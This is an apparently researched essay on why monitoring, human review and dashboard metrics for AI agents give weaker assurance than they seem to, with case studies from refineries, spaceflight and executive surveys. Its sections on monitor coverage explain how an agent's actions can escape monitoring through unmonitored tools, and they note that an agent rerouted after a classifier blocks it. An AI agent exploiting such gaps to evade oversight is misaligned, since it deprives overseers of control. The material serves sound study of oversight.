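The results also show that a second check can add little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them. If the testers' judgment had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused 13.6 percent, or about 16. Combining both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

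Experienced users seem to supervise differently from new ones. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble, which could be better oversight, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

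### Ben Green's argument against relying on a human reviewer

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. The policies still legitimize flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person checks every decision. This gives the agency a false sense of security and shifts the blame for errors to the reviewer. Green later added that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

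The evidence for the first part of this argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but the median participant in the intrusion experiment caught more than 80 percent of the attacks. Those participants had a guide to judging each alarm and no other work to do.

Human oversight can legitimize a flawed system, depending on what the agency would do without it. If the agency would otherwise have tested the algorithm harder or rejected it, adding a reviewer makes the public less safe, but if it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a weak reviewer may prevent some harm. A survey of policies can't show how often each happens. Green's remedy, which works in both cases, is to require agencies to produce evidence that people can do the proposed oversight before relying on it.

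His argument concerns governments, but a company can make the same mistake by naming an employee as the "human in the loop" and then treating the risk as handled. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that such an employee would need enough understanding to recognize when to step in and enough control to do it. They warn that an employee without control is responsible for preventing harm but has no means of doing so.

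### Do small gaps compound?

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) makes a more general case against relying on monitoring. He writes that "observation is not governance" because a monitor can only report a violation after it has happened. He doesn't count a system that can block actions as a monitor, so his claim is partly true by definition. His distinction is close to the one between detective and preventive controls.

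McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, also argues that small gaps in monitoring become large ones over a long task. Suppose a monitor covers 99 percent of the ways an agent can act. If each action has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping the monitor, the probability that none of the 100 actions in a task escapes is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so at least one escapes in about 63 percent of such tasks. With 1,000 actions, at least one escapes in 99.996 percent of tasks.

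The arithmetic is correct, but actions in the same task are rarely independent. An agent tends to use the same few tools repeatedly, and a monitor tends to cover a tool completely or not at all. If 1 percent of tasks run entirely through an unmonitored tool and the rest are fully covered, the monitor misses 1 percent of actions, but only 1 percent of tasks have a gap. If every task instead ends with one unmonitored step, such as sending an email, every task has a gap. With 99 percent coverage, anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of tasks can have a gap, and a company has to check where its gaps are to know its own figure.

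Most unseen actions are also harmless. In the earlier example, 100 of a million daily actions were harmful. A monitor that misses a random 1 percent of actions would miss about one harmful action a day, or one for every 10,000 tasks of 100 actions each. But if an attacker deliberately uses the unmonitored tool, the monitor could miss all 100. McCann's warning is therefore more serious for attacks than for accidents.

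Compounding can help the defender too, because some harms take many steps and each step is another chance to detect them. If a company had an independent 6.4 percent chance of stopping an attack at each of ten steps, it would stop about 48 percent of attacks (1 − 0.936^10). The assumption of independence is just as doubtful here. The same few people were on duty for all 1,101 alerts at the supercomputing center, so the alerts were not independent chances.

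McCann prefers a design in which an agent can't act directly. It submits each action as a request to a single gate, which checks permissions before carrying it out. This would block many of the ways to bypass monitoring, though McCann says most existing agent frameworks would have to be rebuilt to use it. He also says that a gate would enforce even a bad policy, and a permission check alone would not catch the wrong digit in the supplier case. He accepts that layers of imperfect checks can be safe enough for many uses.

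### When detection prevents more harm

The estimate of 6 harms in 100 assumes that a person must respond to each alert before the harm occurs. Detection is more useful when software can respond, when someone can undo the action, or when the harm builds up slowly.

If software blocked every event it flagged, the last three steps of the chain would disappear, and the company would prevent 53 harms in 100 instead of 6. But each false alarm would then stop legitimate work. At the supercomputing center, software handled 44.9 percent of alerts without human help. The center designed it to act only on high-confidence patterns, but roughly two-fifths of those alerts were still benign triggers. A coding agent can tolerate such mistakes more easily. When Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row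 or 20 in a session. The 4,000 false alarms in the earlier calculation would mostly just make the agent try again.

Staff can still respond after an agent has acted if they can undo the action. For example, they can delete a draft that contains confidential data, but they can't recall the data once the agent has emailed it to a stranger. If staff can reverse 90 percent of the harms they recognize, the last rate in the chain rises from 0.30 to 0.90, and the company prevents or repairs about 19 harms in 100. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of almost a million sampled agent actions were irreversible, but Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often couldn't see what its customers' systems did afterwards. At a million actions a day, 0.8 percent would still be 8,000 irreversible actions, which may include a disproportionate share of the serious harms.

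Slow or repeated harms give reviewers still more time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from reviewing data collected over days or weeks. The slower review lets an organization retrain or redesign the system to prevent future harm. Suppose an agent misreads one format of supplier letter and enters 50 wrong account numbers a year. A reviewer who finds the pattern after a month is too late to stop about four of these errors, but fixing the fault prevents the other 46.

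For the same reason, a response that is too slow for one kind of harm may be fast enough for another. Yang and colleagues found that the supercomputing center discovered 66 percent of successful attacks on the day they began. Same-day detection would be too late to stop a payment that clears in an hour, but it would have ended the 76-day theft at Equifax on the first day.

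## What dashboards count, and what happens when the counts become targets

A dashboard shows totals that the software can calculate from its own records. It can't show how many harms a company has prevented, because nobody can count harms that didn't happen. Managers have to infer from the totals whether the risk is growing or shrinking, and the same total is often consistent with either.

### Seven common measures

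| Measure | What it counts | Risk claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Calls that reached the AI gateway | The company knows how much AI its staff use |
| Tokens | Text that the models read and wrote | Teams that use little AI pose little risk |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their price | AI use is under control because it is within budget |
| Latency | Time the model took to respond | The system is working properly |
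| Blocked prompts | Prompts that a filter stopped | The filter stops the dangerous prompts |
| Policy violations | Events that matched a rule | Staff and agents otherwise follow the policy |
| Systems registered | AI systems on the company's list, as a percentage of those it knows about | Someone has assessed and limited the risks of those systems |

Requests, tokens, cost and latency measure how much work the models did and how fast. They are nearly useless for spotting serious harm, because an agent can email a customer list to a stranger quickly, cheaply and in a few hundred tokens. The registration figure doesn't show whether anyone has tested the systems, because an employee can register one just by filling in a form.

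Counts of blocked prompts and policy violations seem more closely related to risk, but managers can read any change in them as good news. They can take a rise as a sign that the filter is catching more, and a fall as a sign that staff have learned the rules. If they welcome a change in either direction, they can't use the counts to spot a problem.

### A fall from 1,000 blocked prompts to 600

Suppose, for simplicity, that a company's AI gateway has a filter that never blocks harmless prompts. Last month the gateway received 100,000 prompts, 2,000 of which contained confidential data. The filter stopped half of those, so the dashboard showed 1,000 blocked prompts, and the other 1,000 leaked to an outside model. This month the dashboard shows 600 blocked prompts.

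| What happened | Confidential prompts at the gateway | Share blocked | Blocked | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 2,000 | 50 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff became more careful | 1,200 | 50 percent | 600 | 600 |
| Someone raised the filter's threshold | 2,000 | 30 percent | 600 | 1,400 |
| Staff moved 800 of these prompts to personal accounts | 1,200 | 50 percent | 600 | 1,400 (600 through the gateway, 800 outside it) |

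The dashboard looks the same whether leaks fell or rose by 40 percent. They would have fallen if staff became more careful, and risen if someone raised the threshold or staff switched to personal accounts.

To check whether the filter changed, the company can run last month's prompts through this month's filter. If it now blocks 600 of them, the filter explains the fall. This is more reliable than looking at the settings, because a vendor can update the filter's software without changing them. The company could also have someone read a random sample of 5,000 prompts that the filter let through. The sample would contain about 70 confidential prompts if the threshold had been raised, or about 30 if staff had become more careful.

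Neither check can distinguish careful staff from staff who switched to personal accounts, because the gateway's records would be almost identical in both cases. Even total traffic would fall by less than 1 percent. The company needs data from outside the gateway, such as network records of office computers connecting to consumer chatbots. The most useful records would be those of people whose prompts the filter blocked last month. If they started visiting a chatbot's website soon afterwards, they probably took their prompts there. Network records don't cover private phones, but an anonymous survey might.

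Filters also block harmless prompts. If 400 of last month's 1,000 blocks were mistakes and someone fixed the filter, blocks would fall to 600 and the number of leaks would not change.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Muller

These numbers become even harder to interpret once someone's pay or reputation depends on them. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the economist Charles Goodhart described the trouble that followed when Britain changed how it managed the money supply in 1971. Central banks were then starting to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets.

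Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018) reprints Goodhart's own account of telling a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart calls his remark a "throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Luck could explain part of the pattern, since whichever measure has looked most stable in the past will probably look less stable later. But if luck were the only cause, the chosen measures would later perform about average, and Goodhart observed that they did worst.

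He gives two reasons why the law often holds. People change their behavior to meet the target, and the authorities who set it also want to claim success, so they may overlook signs of manipulation. A security manager who has promised the board fewer policy violations has both motives. The manager can lower the count by training staff, but also by narrowing the rule or reclassifying violations as minor.

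The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion about social programs in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. For example, if a company rewards teams for having few violations, employees may stop reporting their own mistakes, and the company loses the chance to correct them.

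A measure can also be wrong before anyone makes it a target. This happens through the streetlight effect, when people choose a measure only because the data are plentiful. Rao and colleagues describe workshops where attendees named both Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect as major challenges in monitoring AI, even for organizations that had balanced their incentives carefully.

The historian Jerry Muller (2018) uses the term "metric fixation" for the beliefs that standardized numbers can and should replace judgment based on experience, and that rewards and penalties tied to those numbers are the best way to motivate people. His list of the resulting distortions, quoted in Reading the Markets (2018), begins with measuring whatever is easiest to measure, then measuring something simple when the desired outcome is complex.

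Muller mainly distinguishes between using numbers for diagnosis and using them for reward. A police department can use crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars. But if officers' promotions depend on the crime rate, some will leave crimes unrecorded or downgrade them to lesser offenses. Surgeons can learn from comparing their success rates, but when the rates are public, some refuse to operate on difficult cases.

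He became interested in the subject while chairing a university history department, where he had to produce more and more performance data. Some of it was useful, but much of it "was read by no one", according to a passage quoted in strategy+business' *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*. In its introduction to an interview with him, the software company SAP summarizes his view that standardized measurement "helps organizations feel good about monitoring themselves".

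### Injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180. Workers had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), 16 minutes before the explosion the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower when the actual level was 158 feet.

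BP had judged the refinery's safety mainly by its rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls and vehicle accidents. In July 2004, the site reported its "best ever" injury rate to BP's chief executive for refining. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

Process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, had been getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, incidents in which material escaped from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. Over the same period, the share of process-safety tasks the refinery completed on schedule fell from 95 to 79 percent, below the target of 90 percent.

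The injury rate did not reflect this because falls and explosions have different causes. A company can prevent many falls by getting workers to follow rules, but preventing explosions depends much more on pipes, valves, alarms and maintenance. Falls are also common enough to produce a steady rate, whereas explosions are so rare that a refinery can go years without one while its equipment decays. The official injury rate also excluded deaths. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, and BP still raised the site's bonuses.

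BP's executives had better information than the injury rate. They considered intervening at the refinery, but the company's head of refining safety said they held back because injury rates had improved. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that relying on injury rates had given BP a "false sense of confidence". It added that other companies used injury rates in the same way, and accepted that personal safety had improved significantly. The refinery's plan said that staff were not reporting every incident for fear of the consequences, so the rate may have been somewhat too low. But BP's main error was to treat the injury rate as a measure of explosion risk, which would have been a mistake even if every figure had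 been accurate.

Better measures might not have prevented the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board also blamed years of budget cuts, faulty instruments, poor training and schedules that kept workers on the job for 29 days or more without a day off. Still, the good injury rate gave executives a reason not to act on what they knew about these problems. A company could make the same mistake with AI if it took a low number of blocked prompts as evidence that its agents enter the right bank details.

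### Token leaderboards

In 2026, several technology companies ranked their employees by how much AI they used. *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026) defines "tokenmaxxing" as encouraging employees to use as many tokens as possible, usually so that they will experiment with AI and automate routine work. Some executives endorsed the idea. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that something is wrong if an engineer who earns $500,000 isn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

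Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) summarized in May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly asked staff, "Please don’t use AI just for the sake of using AI". In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon and Meta had both scrapped the tracking. Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and capped employees' spending.

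Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to figures quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter. At list prices that would have cost $900 million, but the newsletter assumes Meta got a discount and puts the likely bill at $100 million or more. Colleagues could read the top-ranked employees' prompts, which showed that the work was throwaway. One developer also blamed some outages on careless AI-generated code, though that is one person's impression. The evidence that people inflated their token counts comes from more than one company.

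Computing's *Tokenmaxxing* reports that one user sent Claude about 460,000 prompts in nine working days, or about 51,000 a day. Only autonomous agents could reach that rate. A dashboard that counted requests would have made this one person's usage look like that of a whole department.

These leaderboards measured productivity, but they can also distort a security team's figures. Suppose a company records 100 policy violations in 50,000 requests, a rate of 0.2 percent. If a leaderboard prompts staff to send another 50,000 pointless but harmless requests, the security dashboard will show a rate of 0.1 percent, even though the number of violations hasn't changed.

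*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from DORA, a Google research program on software development, says leaderboards can encourage hesitant developers to explore new tools at fairly low stakes. Adoption doesn't guarantee results, but a team has to try the tools to get any. That is a reason to count tokens for a few months to see who has started, but a much weaker reason to keep ranking people who already use AI every day.

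### Using metrics well

Muller does not want organizations to stop measuring. He writes that "measurement demands judgment" about whether to measure, what to measure, how much the result matters, whether to attach rewards or penalties, and who should see the figures. Someone who knows the work has to make these decisions, because they can tell which cases are harder or more important than they look from the numbers.

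Most of the measures on an AI dashboard pass this test for some purpose. Engineers need latency figures to find a slow server, and Computing points out that tokens are a useful measure of cost and capacity. Anthony Moisant, chief information officer of the job site Indeed, told Computing that his company tracks token use in the background but has no interest in leaderboards. Token counts can help a finance team plan its budget, but they can do harm when managers use them to rank employees.

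Texas City also offers some evidence for targets. Until 2003, completing process-safety tasks on schedule counted toward the refinery's bonuses. The manager responsible for process safety said the completion rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula. If he was right, the reward had kept people working on tasks that helped prevent explosions. Some workers may only have marked tasks as complete, since consultants found that the site had a "check the box" mentality. But removing the target while continuing to reward low injury rates probably made things worse.

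The Baker panel recommended more measures, of two kinds. Lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong, such as leaks. Leading indicators show whether people are maintaining safeguards, such as by inspecting equipment on time. For a company whose agents update supplier records, the count of wrong account numbers found each month would be a lagging indicator, and the share of changes that a second employee checked would be a leading one. Using both makes it harder to improve the figures without improving safety. If the reviewer approves every change unread, the share of checked changes stays at 100 percent, but the errors that get through will eventually show up when suppliers complain about missing payments.

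The security specialist Ali Nouman makes a more specific proposal for AI, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. He argues that security reports mostly measure activity, such as how many vulnerabilities a team has closed or controls it has deployed, and that boards should ask about exposure instead. His questions include what percentage of its AI use the company can see, how many of its accounts belong to software rather than people, which autonomous decisions nobody could audit, and whether the company is deploying AI faster than it can govern it.

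These questions are better because they cover things the dashboard may leave out. A fall in blocked prompts would be much less reassuring if the company estimated that it could see only 60 percent of its AI use. But Nouman offers no data showing that companies that ask these questions have fewer incidents. He writes that metrics "must predict breach probability", but none of his proposed measures has been shown to do so. Calculating the share of AI use that a company can see also requires an estimate of its total use, which an AI gateway can't provide.

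Exposure measures can become targets too. A manager under pressure to reduce the number of software accounts could let ten agents share one login. The count would fall from ten to one, and investigators could no longer tell which agent had changed a supplier's record.

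## How safety work produces confidence it has not earned

Managers can take false confidence from a dashboard even when its figures are accurate and nobody has tied rewards to them. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, found the same problem in the safety work that came before three major accidents and a series of deaths in a government program. They call a safety activity probatively blind when it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". ("Probative" means serving as proof.)

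Safety work can make a system safer, assess how safe it is, or demonstrate its safety to others. These purposes overlap, since an engineer trying to prove to a regulator that a design is safe may find a fault. Regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. Rae and Alexander study activities for which that assumption is false.

They distinguish this failure from others that can look similar after an accident. The examples here apply those distinctions to the agent that updates supplier records.

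| Failure | In the supplier case |
|---|---|
| Nobody performed the check | The company planned to phone suppliers but never did |
| The check raised concern, but the response failed | A clerk reported wrong account numbers, and the agent kept running |
| Nobody expected the activity to reveal danger | Staff put up posters about careful use of AI |
| The check concerned a different danger | A team tested whether the agent would reveal passwords |
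| Probative blindness | Managers reviewed a dashboard that can't show wrong account numbers and concluded that the records were right |

Rae and Alexander identify a blind activity as a check that people expected to learn from but that left their beliefs about safety unchanged. This criterion alone is too broad, because a good check that finds nothing wrong may also leave beliefs unchanged. They avoid this difficulty in their case studies by including only activities connected with a cause of the accident, so there was always a problem to find. A company that has had no accident can't do this, but it can ask what result of the check would have lowered anyone's confidence.

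### Battery scans and missing foam records

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within nine days. One caught fire on a parked plane, and the other forced an emergency landing. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had CT-scanned every battery for debris and wrinkled windings and had rejected less than 1 percent. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either defect, so a battery with debris inside would have passed about as easily as a clean one.

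GS Yuasa had also driven a nail through a battery cell in 2006 to cause a short circuit, and concluded that the fault would not spread to other cells. It documented only one such test, which used a development version of the battery and did not reach the maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, relied on the conclusion in its risk assessment. Boeing relied on Thales, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's analysis. All four organizations relied on the same weak test.

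The assessment put the chance of a cell releasing smoke at less than one in 10 billion flight hours. Two such events happened in the first 52,000 hours. If the assessment had been right, the chance of even one in that time would have been less than 1 in 190,000.

Rae and Alexander's account of the space shuttle Columbia shows how people can mistake missing records for evidence of safety. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least four earlier flights. Yet before the previous mission, a NASA report had put the probability of losing foam there at 1 percent. The calculation left out several known losses. It also assumed that no foam had come off on any flight without a recorded loss, although on many flights nobody had observed or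 recorded the state of the foam. A later review put the probability of a loss at 10 percent.

A company would make the same mistake if it counted every AI session without a logged incident as safe, when 40 percent of its sessions were never logged.

### Why people stop learning from their checks

An unexpected test result can mean that the system is faulty or that the test is. People who already believe in the system tend to blame the test. NASA had 111 successful missions behind it, and GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service without a case of the runaway overheating that caused the fires. During Columbia's last flight, a software model predicted dangerous damage to the wing. The engineers thought the model overestimated damage, and they judged the actual damage acceptable. They still had doubts, but these came through less clearly as the result was passed up to the mission's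 managers.

Strong prior belief is one of seven conditions that Rae and Alexander think lead to probative blindness. Staff may also lack the skill or tools for a proper check, or work too far from the people who run the system. Some organizations come to care more about completing the required checks than about what the checks find. Others treat a check as successful only if it finds no problems, or leave no time or money to fix any. The least obvious condition is a desire for certainty. In all four cases, senior managers expressed concern about safety and asked for reassurance, which their organizations supplied.

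Rae and Alexander present these causes as cautious hypotheses. They studied only projects that ended badly, and they accepted the causal claims in the official reports. They also say that the same conditions are common in organizations that work with dangerous systems, so finding one in a company is a reason to examine what its checks can detect, but doesn't show that they miss problems.

### How much a green screen proves

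Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should change a belief. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a dashboard with a green status mark, the rule is:

odds after seeing green = odds before × P(green | controlled) / P(green | not controlled)

A green screen is evidence that a risk is controlled only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the risk is controlled than when it is not. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and if it is 1, the screen provides no evidence. The ratio for GS Yuasa's scans was close to 1 for the defects that mattered. It was also close to 1 for the absence of alerts about encrypted traffic from Equifax's inspection device after the device's certificate expired.

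Suppose that the accounts department considers its risk controlled if 0.05 percent of the agent's record changes, or 5 a year, leave a wrong account number in place. If the second employee's review and the phone calls have lapsed, 0.5 percent do, or 50 a year. The dashboard shows green each month unless the AI gateway goes down, too many API calls return errors, or a serious alert stays open. None of these conditions involves checking an account number, though a supplier's complaint occasionally leads someone to open an alert. The dashboard is therefore green in 98 percent of months if the risk is controlled and 97 percent if it isn't.

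Likelihood ratio: 0.98 / 0.97 ≈ 1.01

A manager who began the month 50 percent sure that the risk was controlled should be 50.3 percent sure after a green result. Twelve green months, counted as independent evidence, would raise that only to 53 percent. It is easy to read too much into these results because 98 percent sounds like high accuracy, and a manager who has only ever seen the controls working may not ask about the 97 percent of months that are green when they aren't.

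For comparison, suppose a clerk phones the suppliers behind 600 randomly chosen changes that have already been through the company's checks. On average, the clerk should find 0.3 wrong numbers if the risk is controlled and 3 if it isn't.

| Wrong numbers among 600 | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 94 percent |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60 percent |
| 2 | 0.15 | 13 percent |

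Before the clerk picks up the phone, the company knows that finding two wrong account numbers would sharply lower its confidence. It can apply the same test to its dashboard by having managers write down, at the start of a month, which reading would make them suspend the agent. If they can't name a reading that is likely to appear when account numbers are wrong, a month of green readings shouldn't reassure them.

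A dashboard that fails this test can still be useful as an alarm. Suppose a rule never fires while the controls are working, and fires in 5 percent of months when they have lapsed. A month without an alert is then very weak evidence that the controls are working, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 (1 / 0.95), but a single alert proves that they have lapsed.

People can also weaken good evidence by repeating a test until they like the answer. Hours before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its crew tested whether the cement in the well was holding back oil and gas. Pressure rose in the drill pipe, and the crew should have treated this as a failed test. Instead, they explained it away as a "bladder effect", ran a revised test on a different pipe, and accepted that result.

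If a check passes 90 percent of sound systems and 20 percent of faulty ones, a sound system is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. If staff may repeat a failed check up to twice and report only the pass, 99.9 percent of sound systems and 49 percent of faulty ones will eventually pass, and the ratio drops to about 2. An administrator who adjusts an alert threshold until the dashboard turns green similarly weakens the evidence, and people who see only the final screen cannot tell.

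### Security theater

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, defines "security theater" as measures that make people feel more secure without doing anything to improve their security. His examples include guards who check photo IDs at office buildings, and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after September 11 with no bullets in their guns. He dates the term to 2003 in an essay reprinted in *Entries Tagged "security theater"*.

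Schneier (2007) defends some security theater in *In Praise of Security Theater*. He describes a hospital that attached radio tags to newborn babies, with sensors that set off an alarm if a baby left the maternity ward. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, with about 4 million births a year, so the risk was about 1 in 375,000. He thinks the tags were mainly there to reassure mothers. The mothers feared abduction more than the risk justified, and the tags brought their feelings closer to the facts. By the same reasoning, security theater does harm when people already feel safer than they are.

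This defense could apply when a company shows a dashboard to customers who overestimate the danger of its chatbot, but it is much weaker when the company shows one to its own executives. Unlike a new mother, who doesn't set the hospital's security budget, executives decide how much to spend on AI controls, and they may spend too little if a dashboard has reassured them. They may also need less reassurance in the first place. In *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, top executives were on average half as worried as consumers about whether companies follow responsible AI principles. The comparison doesn't show which group is right.

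Calling every imperfect check theater would also be a mistake. Schneier notes that in early 2022, New York restaurants asked for vaccine cards that anyone could have forged. He still felt safer, and thought the checks were useful because most people complied and a few cheats would not undermine them. A rule against pasting customer data into chatbots may work the same way. It won't stop an employee determined to steal the data, but it could prevent many careless leaks.

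### Deception, ceremony and sincere error

The person presenting a reassuring dashboard may not believe it. A salesperson deceives the buyer by advertising 99 percent coverage while knowing that the figure excludes traffic that bypasses the gateway. A compliance manager who prints the same figure every quarter because the board expects it may not be trying to convince anyone. A director who reads the figure and concludes that the company monitors nearly all its AI use is sincerely mistaken.

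The compliance manager's habit resembles what John Kelsey and Schneier, borrowing a term from Randy Steve Waldman, call a "rational astrology". People treat such a practice as though it works, for social or institutional reasons, despite little evidence that it does. *Rational Astrologies and Security* (Schneier, 2025) quotes their explanation of why a sensible person might go along with one. Following an outdated security rule is easier than persuading a boss to take the risk of dropping it. An organization may also need to show regulators or a jury that it did everything possible, even if little was possible. The result can be decoupling, a gap between formal policy and daily practice.

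The same approval can mean different things to the people who issue it and those who rely on it. A ProPublica report, quoted on Schneier's blog, describes a Microsoft product reviewed by the federal program that approves cloud services for government use. The reviewers had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" because Microsoft had not documented its security properly. The program authorized the product anyway, with a warning to agencies considering it. An official who saw only the authorization could have trusted the product more than the reviewers did.

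People's actions are often the best evidence of what they believe. A manager who privately distrusts the dashboard will probably keep phoning suppliers, while one who trusts it may stop. Rae and Alexander also infer beliefs from actions, but their method assumes that nobody was willfully negligent, so it can't show how many of the errors they describe were sincere. The board that investigated the Columbia accident called the 99 percent calculation a "sleight-of-hand effort", which suggests something closer to deception.

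A company needs to know which problem it has before trying to fix it. Explaining likelihood ratios could help the director, but the salesperson already knows what the figure leaves out. The compliance manager will probably continue until the board asks for something else.

### Surveys of executives' confidence

Many executives say they aren't confident in their AI controls, so false confidence in those controls isn't universal. The advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in ten industries between February 23 and March 18, 2026. Its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78 percent lacked "strong confidence" that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. The report's breakdowns count people who were "very confident", so the 78 percent probably includes some who were fairly confident. A Grant Thornton press release changed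 the wording to "full confidence", which is a stricter standard.

Only 7 percent of leaders whose companies were still piloting AI were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 74 percent of those whose companies had fully integrated it. The survey measured expectations and included no audits, yet Grant Thornton tells readers that the second group is "10 times more likely to pass" one. Companies that have fully integrated AI may have better controls, or their leaders may have grown used to it, as NASA did with foam falling off the shuttle.

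Confidence also varied by job. Grant Thornton's *Without C-suite alignment, AI performance sputters* reports that 47 percent of chief information and technology officers were very confident of passing, compared with 30 percent of chief financial officers. Seventy-five percent of chief information officers were very confident that they could introduce AI across the company, compared with 36 percent of technology staff. This fits the idea that doubts among staff become weaker as they are passed up to executives, but operations departments showed the reverse. Only 11 percent of chief operating officers said their company had fully implemented an AI strategy, compared with 26 percent of operations respondents overall.

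Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*. Fewer than half could confidently say where their AI agents were, what the agents could access, or what they had permission to do.

Other surveys found much more confidence. In 2025, AuditBoard, which sells compliance software, surveyed more than 400 audit, risk and compliance professionals in four countries. It reported that 92 percent were confident in their visibility into third-party AI, while only two-thirds of organizations formally assessed its risks. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least a quarter were confident even though their organizations did no formal assessment.

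In March 2026 the same company, now called Optro, announced that only 25 percent of enterprises had "full visibility" (Optro, 2026). Confidence may have fallen in the meantime, but the change of question probably explains much of the difference, since a person can be confident in an incomplete view.

The most direct evidence of a contradiction comes from *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a survey of 418 IT and security professionals conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Token Security, which sells software for finding and securing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Sixty-eight percent of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, but 82 percent had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. If both percentages have the same base, at least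 half of the respondents gave both answers (68 + 82 − 100 = 50).

These answers don't necessarily conflict. Good visibility should make it possible to find unknown agents, and a team may be confident now because it found the agents it had missed. The title also overstates the result, since an agent is no longer unknown to a company that has discovered it. The Cloud Security Alliance interprets the result more carefully in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), saying that companies may know enough about their agents for daily operations but not enough to be sure that their controls cover every one.

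These sponsors all sell something to companies that worry about AI risk. A finding that executives doubt their controls helps sell advice, and one that their confidence is misplaced helps sell software. This gives the sponsors a reason to choose the more alarming wording, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Confidence compared with performance

Even perfect survey data on confidence could not show whether the confidence was justified, because that requires testing the companies. If 22 percent of companies expect to pass an audit and 22 percent would pass, executives might be judging their companies correctly, or the confident companies might be the ones that would fail.

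In August and September 2025, EY tested 975 top executives' knowledge of AI controls, though not the controls themselves, by asking them to match the right controls to five AI risks. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, only 12 percent matched all five correctly. About a quarter of chief information and technology officers did so, but only 11 percent of chief risk officers and 6 percent of chief executives. Yet 85 percent of respondents also said their organizations were implementing continuous monitoring of AI agents. Many companies are therefore adopting monitoring under leaders who may not know which risks it addresses.

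The 12 percent figure is less damning than it looks, because one mistake was enough to fail. If executives had a 65 percent chance of getting each of the five answers right, independently, about 12 percent would get all five right (0.65^5 ≈ 0.12). EY's press release, *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*, says only that 12 percent "answered correctly", which a reader could take as the share who got a typical question right. EY also decided which controls counted as correct, and some of its choices may be debatable.

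*Cyber Workforce Benchmark Report* (Blythe and Cavalencia, 2025) compares confidence with performance more directly, but in cybersecurity generally rather than in AI monitoring. The authors' employer, Immersive, sells cybersecurity drills. In its survey of 500 security professionals and leaders in the United States and Britain, 94 percent believed they would be effective in a crisis. In a simulated ransomware attack, 187 professionals made the right decision only 22 percent of the time.

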